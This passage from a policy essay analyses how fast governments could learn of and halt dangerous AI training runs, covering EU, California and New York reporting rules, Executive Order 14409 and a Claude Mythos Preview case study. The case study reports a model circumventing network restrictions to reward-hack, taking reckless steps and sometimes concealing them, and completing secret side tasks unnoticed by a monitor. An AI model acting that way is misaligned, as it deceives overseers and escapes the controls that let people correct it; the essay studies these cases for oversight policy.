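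The objection to mid-run reports is weakest for theft. If a thief can do the post-training, only reports on pre-training can arrive in time. The objection is strongest for misuse after release, because the developer can run better tests on a model much closer to the final one and still report weeks before release.

### Restraint before training

Barnett thinks governments would have to act even earlier. To avoid catastrophically dangerous models, he argues, they most likely have to prevent anyone from training them, because nobody can verify that every copy of a trained model is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and the weights of leading open models fill only about a terabyte. Even tamper-proof training logs would not prove that nobody had extracted a copy by other means. Barnett points out that the developer itself might try to extract one, which would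 be much easier for it than for an outsider.

He is especially concerned about models that can automate AI research. Such a model could discover better algorithms simply by running, and governments would find it hard to restrict research that no longer depended on a small number of people. Since nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do, or where the point of no return lies, he advises governments not to wait for clearer signals before acting.

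The uncertainty makes this policy burdensome as well as urgent, because officials who can't tell which planned runs are dangerous have to stop every run above some size. If one frontier run in twenty produces a dangerous model, as in the earlier illustration, 19 of every 20 stops would be unnecessary. That could still be worthwhile if the twentieth model might cause an irreversible catastrophe, but hardly if it would cause a wave of fraud. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that AI can be misused but warns about the burdens of extreme measures. Nuclear nonproliferation required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite the advantage that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium.

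Stopping a run part-way would keep some of the benefits of Barnett's approach. If a developer stops after using 60 per cent of the planned compute, anyone else must supply the other 40 per cent to finish the model, which for a frontier model still takes a large cluster that governments can find. This works only if the checkpoint is not already dangerous, and only until better algorithms let a small cluster finish the training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so the protection might be brief.

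He still recommends that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities, and he also suggests outside audits and even resident inspectors. Governments need this information to decide when to impose restraint. In his scheme, a mid-run report on one model would mostly help governments decide whether to allow the next.

### The first dangerous model as a warning

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that dangerous abilities will spread, but concludes that a government trying to keep a fixed ability away from terrorists for good would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. Once one developer has reached a certain level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner estimates that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end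 gaming chip only a couple of years later.

She proposes that governments treat the first such model as a warning. The period before the ability becomes widely available is an "adaptation buffer", during which society can strengthen its defences. Power companies and hospitals could use the best available models to improve their cybersecurity. Governments could expand screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines.

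The buffer has become quite short. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more here than overall ability. Six months is long enough to fix many known software flaws, but not to overhaul the security of a country's power grid or develop a new class of vaccine.

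Toner wants to lengthen the buffer, partly by delaying the spread of dangerous abilities and partly by forecasting them sooner. Mid-run reports would help with forecasting. In the example above, officials who first learned of the ability at release would have a 120-day buffer before criminals could download a comparable model. With the report on day 117 they would have 165 days, and with an accurate forecast on day 30 of pre-training they would have 252. They could use a forecast to prepare defences even if it was too uncertain to justify a pause, since the defences would still be useful if the ability arrived a few months later or from another company.

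A buffer gives no protection if thieves take the first model. It can also disappear if somebody finds a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner accepts that the strategy may fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once. She does not extend it to models that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Such models are among the risks that worry Barnett most. A government could reasonably follow Toner's approach to misuse and still want a way to stop a run that might produce an uncontrollable model.

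### Reports that continue through post-training

The simplest fix is to continue the reports after pre-training ends. Some post-training stages last only days, so monthly reports would miss them. Developers could instead report specific events, such as the start of a large reinforcement-learning run, distillation from a stronger model, a big increase in how long the model may reason, or the model's first use of new tools. They could announce a planned change on the day they decide on it and send test results later.

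OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that post-training offers opportunities to intervene. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. A model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After this finding and the July incident, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

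OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold. A government that received the same evidence at the same time could have checked the new precautions during the pause and started preparing for the release. A report that covered only the period up to the end of pre-training would have included none of this.

Even complete reports on post-training would miss some dangers. A developer might make many small changes to an internal model, none large enough to require a report. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one they reported, so that small gains are counted together. Groups of agents would be harder to deal with. Kwon and Casper warn that several AI systems working together can behave in ways that none of them does alone, so tests on a single copy may be falsely reassuring.

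After release, users find new prompts and tools, and they can pay for a model to work on a problem for much longer than the developer's testers allowed. Barnett notes that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of computing, it may be possible only on large clusters, which governments could monitor. Monitoring clusters would not help with a model that becomes dangerous on modest hardware. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can continue the post-training, and the original developer's reports will not cover the result.

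## How long governments take to interpret, decide and act

Even reports that cover both pre-training and post-training come too late if officials need more time to respond than the reports give them. In the 100-day example, a test result takes a week to reach the government. Current reporting rules mostly concern a model's release or an accident, and the EU, California and New York set no deadline for reporting checkpoint results.

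### When the required reports would arrive

Suppose again that pre-training ends on day 100, post-training ends and staff start using the model on day 120, and the company releases it on day 162. The run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about as many as Grok 4's training used.

The duty most closely tied to training is in the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The example run passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on day 2, so the notice is due by day 16 at the latest. It should usually come earlier, because developers allocate their compute in advance and can tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Act's *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this reason. PPC Land's *EU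 clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty extends to the planning phase.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. Most frontier models do, so officials mainly learn from the notice when to have their testers ready.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories run light tests throughout a model's development, at trigger points such as a given amount of training compute. They put the results that matter for judging the risks in a Model Report, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must send this report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith,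 the developer can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

Under the code, a developer's safety framework could reach the AI Office in the middle of a run. A developer new to the rules has four weeks after its notice to confirm the framework, and five business days after that to give the AI Office access. The framework must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. This estimate is the closest thing in the rules to an early forecast, but the company can give a range of dates and might not review the framework again for a year.

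The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A model still in pre-training is not yet in use, so these summaries will normally leave it out. If staff start using the example model on day 120, the next quarterly summary could arrive any time up to day 211. It has a slightly less than even chance of arriving before the release on day 162.

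SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, ordinarily allows 72 hours. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

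Both states count four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If the example model deceived its developer in this way on day 110, outside such a test, the New York report would be due on day 113, a week before staff started using the model, and the California report on day 125, five days after they started.

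| Information | Deadline | Arrival in the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice of compute | Two weeks after the developer knows | Before the run, or by day 16 |
| EU safety framework (new developer) | Four weeks after the notice, plus five business days | About day 35, if the notice comes on the first day |
| New York report of deception on day 110 | 72 hours | Day 113 |
| California report of the same incident | 15 days | Day 125 |
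| EU Model Report | Release, or up to 15 business days later | Day 162 to 183 |
| California summary of internal-use risk | Every three months | Day 120 to 211 |

The rules also differ on stolen weights. Samwald and colleagues give signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which somebody copies the weights. If a theft happened on day 71 and the company noticed at once, it would have to report it to the AI Office by day 76. In California, the developer does not have to report the theft until it has led to harm.

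A prompt report may still go to the wrong people. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, does not require it to. New York's reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Someone in these offices has to recognise that a report matters and get it to people who can test the model, which adds days before interpretation begins.

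### How much testing an evaluator can do

The obvious bodies to interpret a worrying result are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute. Both depend heavily on companies' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that give NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release.

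METR's figure of one to two weeks for measuring a model's time horizon is a reasonable estimate for one careful round of tests. An agency worried about cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control needs several kinds of test. It can run them at the same time if enough specialists are free when a report arrives, so total headcount is a poor guide to its speed.

A standard result from queueing theory shows how quickly delays grow. If one team takes a fixed time D over each model, models arrive at random, and the team is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before testing begins is

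wait = ρD / (2(1 − ρ)).

Suppose a team takes 14 days to evaluate each model, and a new model arrives every 21 days on average. The team is busy two-thirds of the time. Each model waits an average of 14 days before its evaluation starts, so results take 28 days on average, and about a third take more than 30 days. If models arrive every 16 days instead, the average wait rises to 49 days, even though the team works at the same speed. Doubling the team's speed at that point would cut the average wait to about three days.

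Government delay is the main weakness of a mandatory review with a deadline. Bills before Congress would require evaluation before release, and such a law could give the evaluator 30 days. If the company may release its model once the 30 days are up, it can do so without a finished review whenever the evaluator falls behind, which is most likely when several powerful models arrive together. If the company has to wait for an answer, a shortage of testers delays harmless models as well. A legislature that makes companies wait has a strong reason to pay for more testers, since the companies will complain about every delay.

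Mid-run reports would add to officials' workload. If four developers each submitted one checkpoint a month, a new one would arrive about every seven or eight days. A single team that needed two weeks for each would never catch up, and even two teams would be busy nearly all the time. Officials would have to accept the developers' own results for most checkpoints and independently test only those with surprising results. Mulani and Whittlestone's proposed staff of three could read such reports but could hardly test the models too.

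### Executive Order 14409

The recent American attempt to arrange early access to AI models shows how long it takes to set up a procedure, even a voluntary one with the president's backing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, in response to AI's growing usefulness for cyberattack and defence (full text in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

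The order allowed 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models are "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models. Three departments were to lead the work and consult three other offices. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others.

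Government access can last up to 30 days. A draft in May allowed 90, while some in the industry wanted 14. At METR's slower pace, 14 days is enough for one round of tests, 30 for two and 90 for about six. The shorter windows leave almost no time to repeat a test that gives a surprising result, let alone decide how to respond.

The 30 days come before a developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If the public release comes later, the government has more than 30 days to prepare for misuse by ordinary customers. But officials would still get access long after pre-training. If the example company shared its model with partners on day 162, officials would get access on day 132, after its staff had been using the model for 12 days.

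The order does allow earlier contact, because developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition, and that model could be a checkpoint. But they have little incentive to ask early, and the government has no right to insist. The definition also depends only on cyber capabilities, so even an alarming ability to design pathogens would not make a checkpoint qualify.

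The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. It had met its August 1 deadline, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House still did not publish it, and Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not announce when companies would start using it. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still not public. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. By then 133 days had passed since the president signed the order, longer than any of the largest recent training runs whose length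 is known.

Secrecy is partly justified, because a company could train its model on published cyber tests and the tests themselves might help attackers. But a developer that can't see the threshold has to ask how near its checkpoint is, which adds to the reporting delay. Companies that never saw the draft also can't prepare their reports in advance. The White House could probably have avoided this second problem by publishing the procedure and keeping only the tests secret.

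The Congressional Research Service says the arrangement could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also finds the funding unclear. The order relies on existing appropriations and does not settle which organisations should do the technical work or with what resources.

Part of the order could still speed up the government's response. The order gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. With these channels, a government could act on a warning about hacking even if it had no power over the developer. However, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

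### Which powers could stop a run

Stopping a run is technically easy, because developers already resume from checkpoints whenever hardware fails. A company that agreed to pause could do so within hours. Most of the delay comes from finding someone with the authority to order a pause.

A new law takes far too long to affect a training run already in progress. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19. The changes she had negotiated became law on March 27, 2026, and the final version takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after the legislature first passed the bill. A developer could finish five 100-day runs in that time, which doesn't include the time spent writing the bill. An executive order is quicker, but it can only use powers the president already has. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval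 for developing or releasing models, so it provides no basis for halting either.

Governments can use existing emergency powers within days, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. It is much less clear that such powers apply to a model still in training. Export controls restrict transfers of technology to foreign countries and to foreign nationals, including those working in the United States. An export control order might therefore take many of a company's researchers off a project, which would disrupt the training run. But no export takes place when US citizens train a model on American chips in an American data centre.

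Other American powers fit no better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad and the property involves some foreign interest. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders. The Biden administration relied on it for the reporting rules in its 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The government might conceivably use the Act to claim the chips a run needs, but lawyers could argue for weeks over whether Congress intended that use, and a court could suspend the claim in the meantime.

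The EU has explicit powers over general-purpose models, but these also fit release better than training. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine developers that don't comply. The article does not mention halting a training run. The Commission could argue that a pause is a way of reducing risk, and Samwald and colleagues' code covers a model's whole life cycle, including development before release. But the Act exempts development work on models that have not yet reached the market, and a developer with a lot to lose would surely raise that exemption.

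The procedure also takes time. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests access, which it may have to do in writing, stating its legal basis, reasons and a deadline. The Commission can also appoint outside experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* says these evaluation powers took effect on August 2, 2026, two years after the Act itself. The articles set no time limit for completing an evaluation, so an evaluation could easily outlast a training run.

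The legislatures of the three American states have focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The prospect of a fine may make a developer report honestly, but it does not stop a training run.

The remaining option is to ask the company. An official can telephone its chief executive the same day and may get an answer within hours. The company might agree out of concern, or because it depends on the government for contracts and permits. The EU makes some allowance for such agreements, since a developer can offer commitments during the structured dialogue and the Commission can then make them binding. Signatories to the code must also describe whether and how governments influence their decisions to proceed with development. A regulator could read these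 descriptions before a run begins to find out whom to call.

The companies that most need a request are the least likely to comply with it. A developer convinced that a careless rival is only weeks behind may refuse, and the official then has to start again with one of the slower routes. A government that wants its requests to succeed would do well to have an order ready too.

### Conditions agreed in advance

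Much of this delay arises because officials start deciding only after they see the result. Supporters of advance commitments argue that governments and developers can make most of these decisions beforehand, as rules of the form "if this result, then this action". For example, a developer might agree to pause if a checkpoint can take over a simulated company network without help, and to stay paused until outsiders have checked its security. When the result arrives, officials need only confirm that the model met the condition.

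Existing rules already require developers to make some decisions in advance. Samwald and colleagues' code requires them to define risk tiers and describe the safeguards for each tier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to comply with their own frameworks. New York will fine a company that breaks its framework. A company that promised in its framework to pause at a certain threshold would therefore be legally required to do so.

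The promise is hard to rely on because the company writes it and can change it. In California, a large developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. If it raised its threshold on day 60 of a run, the state might not find out until day 90. A firmer arrangement would require the company to get the government's consent for changes during a run. It would also need a penalty that is large compared with the cost of pausing, and a penalty of one or three million dollars is small compared with the cost of a frontier run.

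Conditions agreed in advance also depend heavily on reliable measurement. Officials deciding case by case can discount a result that looks wrong, but an automatic rule removes that safeguard, so chance matters more. Suppose the rule is to pause if the model solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and each task is an independent trial. A model whose true success rate is 45 per cent will trigger the rule by luck about 18 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate is 55 per cent will fail to trigger it about 13 per cent of the time. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, both error rates fall to between 2 and 3 per cent, but somebody has to build and run the extra 300 tasks.

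The developer could instead pause only if the model passed two separate 100-task tests. That would cut false alarms to about 3 per cent, but would miss the more capable model a quarter of the time. The second test would also take another week or two. A better rule would be to tighten security as soon as the model passed once, and pause only if a larger test confirmed the result. The code already works roughly like this, since light tests can lead to a full assessment.

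Adding more tasks does not reduce systematic errors. Raw checkpoints tend to score too low, so the agreement has to specify how much elicitation the developer must do before testing. Otherwise the developer could avoid a pause by testing carelessly, and it would be hard to prove that this was deliberate. Independent testers, or at least an observer with access to the logs, would reduce this problem.

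The parties also have to agree on tests that really indicate danger, and they can't write a sensible condition for an ability nobody has anticipated. They need a condition for ending the pause as well. Without one, they will have the argument they avoided at the start while thousands of chips sit idle. Advance agreement can still be useful, but it suits abilities with good tests, such as hacking, better than it suits deception or the ability to design a new pathogen. For those two, officials may have to settle for agreeing who will decide and how quickly.

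### Fast and slow responses

The table gives rough response times, counted from when a report arrives. The 14 days for testing come from METR's upper figure, the 60 days for a new framework from Order 14409, and the 18 months from the New York law. The other figures are guesses for officials who are reasonably well prepared.

| Speed | Action | Interpretation | Decision | Taking effect | Response time |
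|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | The company pauses at the government's request | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Middling | The company pauses under an agreed condition, after an independent test | 14 days | None | 1 day | 15 days |
| Middling | The government uses an existing emergency power | 14 days | 5 days | 1 day | 20 days |
| Slow | The EU evaluates the model and requests measures | 28 days | 28 days | 7 days | 63 days |
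| Slow | The government sets up a new voluntary framework | 14 days | 60 days | 30 days | 104 days |
| Very slow | The legislature passes a new law | Varies | Over a year | Varies | 18 months or more |

An agreed condition could be as fast as a request if the government trusted the developer's own test. Waiting for an independent test adds about ten days but makes the result much harder for the company to dispute. The emergency power is only a little slower, at 20 days, assuming a court would let the order stand.

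If a model in the 100-day run crosses the danger threshold two doublings of compute before its final total, 68 days of training remain after the report arrives. All the intermediate routes would take effect in time, and the EU's barely would, if the Commission could order a pause. If the model crosses half a doubling before the final total, 22 days remain, which is enough for an agreed condition and just enough for an emergency order. At a quarter of a doubling, 9 days remain, and only a request is fast enough. A request is also the only route fast enough for an eight-day burst of post-training like R1-Zero's, and an official would have to call within the first day or two to prevent most of that training.

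The slow routes look better when the aim is to limit misuse after release. In the half-doubling case, the report arrives on day 78 and the company releases the model on day 162. The EU's 63-day response fits within those 84 days, and the Commission clearly has the power to restrict a model's release. If the first warning comes from post-training and arrives on day 117, only 45 days remain. Consulting the board and arranging access during pre-training would cut about two weeks from the Commission's response. It could then still finish in time if it kept the dialogue with the developer short.

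## Claude Mythos Preview as a test

The 100-day run is an invented example, so this section compares it with a real one, Claude Mythos Preview, which is the best-documented recent case. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages on the model, a technical post about its hacking ability, and a separate assessment of the risk that it would act against Anthropic's wishes.

The evidence about training comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which chose what to publish and had reasons to make the model look both powerful and carefully handled. Outsiders can check what the model can do, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests, including simulated multi-stage attacks. Outsiders have a much harder time checking what Anthropic saw during training, or when. The case can show that a developer may overlook a dangerous ability until late in development, but it is weak evidence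 about how early someone could have found it.

### Signals during training

Anthropic reports that early signs in training suggested Claude Mythos Preview had very strong general capabilities, which worried the company enough to change its procedure. Staff could previously use a new model as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests run during training. This time, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while specialists looked for signs that it might damage the company's own systems.

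The company later tried to measure the jump by combining hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score. It found that its best models' scores had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before. The range is wide partly because the result depends on where the earlier period ends. The estimate is also uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to place the model precisely. An official who asked for the same figure during training would have received an even less precise one.

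Anthropic also saw reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, had the older Claude Opus 4.6 summarise them and flag surprising behaviour, and gave the results to researchers. The model tried to get around network restrictions to find a shortcut in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent, or about 150 attempts and 30 successes per 300,000 episodes. In every case the researchers saw, the model used the access only to complete its task.

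With hindsight, this behaviour suggested both some skill at defeating security measures and a willingness to use it. At the time, Anthropic was concerned but could not tell what it implied for real use. Reward hacking did not clearly mark this model as dangerous, because some had occurred in earlier training runs and it can also reflect badly designed tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that the company looked for loopholes before training and fixed many, but missed some. An official who read a monthly summary would have found the behaviour at least as hard to interpret, and a report that covered only pre-training would have left it out.

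### What the 24-hour review missed

The review consisted of about a dozen quick assessments. Among other things, the team replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers, checked whether the model was hiding abilities, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, although the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing.

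The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring how staff used the model. Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents involved earlier versions. Typically, the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases it seemed to conceal what it had done. Anthropic changed the training in response and considers the final version greatly improved, though not entirely free of the problem.

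Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. The behaviour was rare and appeared in long sessions, which are hard for automated testers to simulate. The small test group used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff later did, and the one-day limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

Rarity alone would have made the behaviour hard to catch in testing. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's completions. If something happens once in 10,000 sessions, testers need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Anthropic's standard behavioural audit runs 2,300, which would give about a one in five chance. The audit uses scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, so its real chances are probably better.

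Government testers with a checkpoint would have had the same difficulty, and without access to the company's internal traffic. They could have learned of these incidents from reporting that continued after the company began using the model internally. That would have been too late to prevent the first incidents, but perhaps not later ones.

The decision to hold a review might have been more useful to officials than the review's results. Officials could understand that a company had introduced a new check because of what it saw in training without having to interpret a benchmark. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important and overlooked detail. A rule could require developers to tell the government the same day they add a safety check or delay internal use. In this case, the notice might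 have arrived only a day before wide internal use began, but six weeks before the public announcement.

### When Anthropic recognised the leap in hacking

The accounts give no exact date on which Anthropic realised how good the model was at hacking, but they suggest it was very soon after internal use began. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* relays the opening of a Bloomberg story about Nicholas Carlini, who tests whether hackers could misuse Anthropic's models. One February evening, while at a wedding in Bali, he tried the model, which had just become available for internal review, and was staggered by what it could do. If it had become available in the February 24 release, he saw the danger within about five days.

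*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes systematic evidence from the month before April 7. When asked, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

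Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically for it, so a report on the aims of the training run would not have mentioned it.

Better tests might have found it earlier, but the obvious ones would not have shown how large the leap was. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, but the company considered that benchmark too easy to be very informative about current models. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws, the score rose from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83. An official would have seen this as progress, probably without much alarm. The Firefox comparison was more revealing, but Anthropic turned it into a formal test only after Mozilla had fixed the flaws.

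Another internal test would have given a better warning. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. If a late checkpoint had shown even one or two results like that, a report on it would have contained a specific warning about hacking.

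Some people doubt that the leap was as large as Anthropic suggested. They point out, as Epoch AI noted in its June review of the public evidence, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. The danger may have been exaggerated, or the benchmarks may not measure the skill that worried Anthropic. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

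### What officials knew and when they acted

It is unclear when Anthropic first briefed the government. The earliest dated report is from March 29, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely. That was 33 days after internal use began and nine days before the announcement. On April 10, Fortune (2026) dated the warnings to at least a month earlier, which would mean by about March 10. Fortune credited this to Axios, but the March 29 article does not say when the warnings began.

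Officials had some notice. Anthropic briefed senior people across the government before the limited release, a company official said in the Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story. Those briefed included staff at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other critical services. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety with the heads of large technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

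Getting the model to the agencies took much longer. On April 14, a White House official told departments to expect more information about access "in the coming weeks". A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still did not have the model, although some other agencies were using it. Anthropic briefed agencies' chief information officers on May 7 and 8, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had had full access for about a week and that the White House had not yet set clear rules for using the model.

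Staff at CISA, the main civilian cyber defence agency, heard about the model before April 7, but the agency did not get full access until at least seven weeks after that date, so the delay was not caused by a lack of warning. A legal dispute may have contributed. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain threat, and in March the company won a court order that blocked a ban on government use of its technology.

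| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic opens an early version to wide internal use | – | 0 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and its limited release | 42 | 42 |
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 | 98 |
| About June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 7 | 105 |
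| June 12 | The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models | 3 | 108 |
| June 26 | The government partly clears the models | 14 | 122 |
| July 1 | Access to the models resumes | 5 | 127 |

The order came 98 days after internal use began, which is about as long as one of the largest pre-training runs takes, and it only started work on a framework for early access. The export-control action came just three days after the release because officials had a specific finding and a power they could already use.

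That finding did not come from training data. The action followed warnings about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* says the jailbreak was apparently reported by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers. Anthropic insisted there had been a misunderstanding, while White House officials suggested that the company's leaders were not taking a legitimate security concern seriously. Three days after the order, Carlini and two senior colleagues were due to meet the Commerce Department, according to reporting cited by Willison (2026).

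A mid-run report would probably not have prevented this dispute. Developers often finish a model's safeguards late, and people look for ways around them after release. Officials could have learned from a checkpoint's test results how much harm a jailbroken model might do, but by June they already had a good idea of that from Mythos Preview.

### If officials had received the cyber finding sooner

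Suppose developers had to report any major new dangerous ability within a week, whether it emerged in pre-training, post-training or internal use. If Anthropic recognised the leap by February 28, its report would have been due by March 7, a month before the announcement. Officials would have had 22 more days than they got from the warnings Axios described on March 29. If Fortune's date is right, they would have gained three days or less. The value of a reporting rule in this case therefore depends heavily on when a private briefing took place.

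Three more weeks of notice could have helped the people who fix software. In the weeks before its April 7 announcement, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, but developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws by then. Security professionals need time to review the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them, so that it doesn't flood maintainers with false or trivial ones. Under its policy, Anthropic can wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details. With earlier notice, the government could have lent reviewers or helped small open-source projects find staff to write patches.

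CISA could also have started arranging access earlier. If its wait of at least seven weeks had begun on March 7, it could have had the model in late April, about six weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5. This assumes officials would have started as soon as the report arrived. That is doubtful, because they moved slowly even after the announcement, when the danger was public and the Treasury secretary was urging banks to look for weaknesses in their systems.

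Anthropic was already cautious about this danger and decided on its own to limit the release, so asking it to hold the model back would have added little. The same report would have been more useful from a developer that planned to sell the model to everyone in March. An early report may therefore be able to achieve more than the Mythos Preview case suggests.

### If the report had said only "stronger than expected"

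A report from January or early February would probably have contained much less. Anthropic had noticed strong general capabilities during training, but it first checked whether the model would misbehave inside the company. The security specialists in the 24-hour review tested whether the model was willing to steal weights or cryptographic keys. A test of willingness reveals little about how well a model could attack other people's software. Anthropic had full access to the model and some of the world's best security researchers, yet it seems to have learned about the model's hacking ability only after opening the model to its staff. Officials with a short written summary would hardly have done better.

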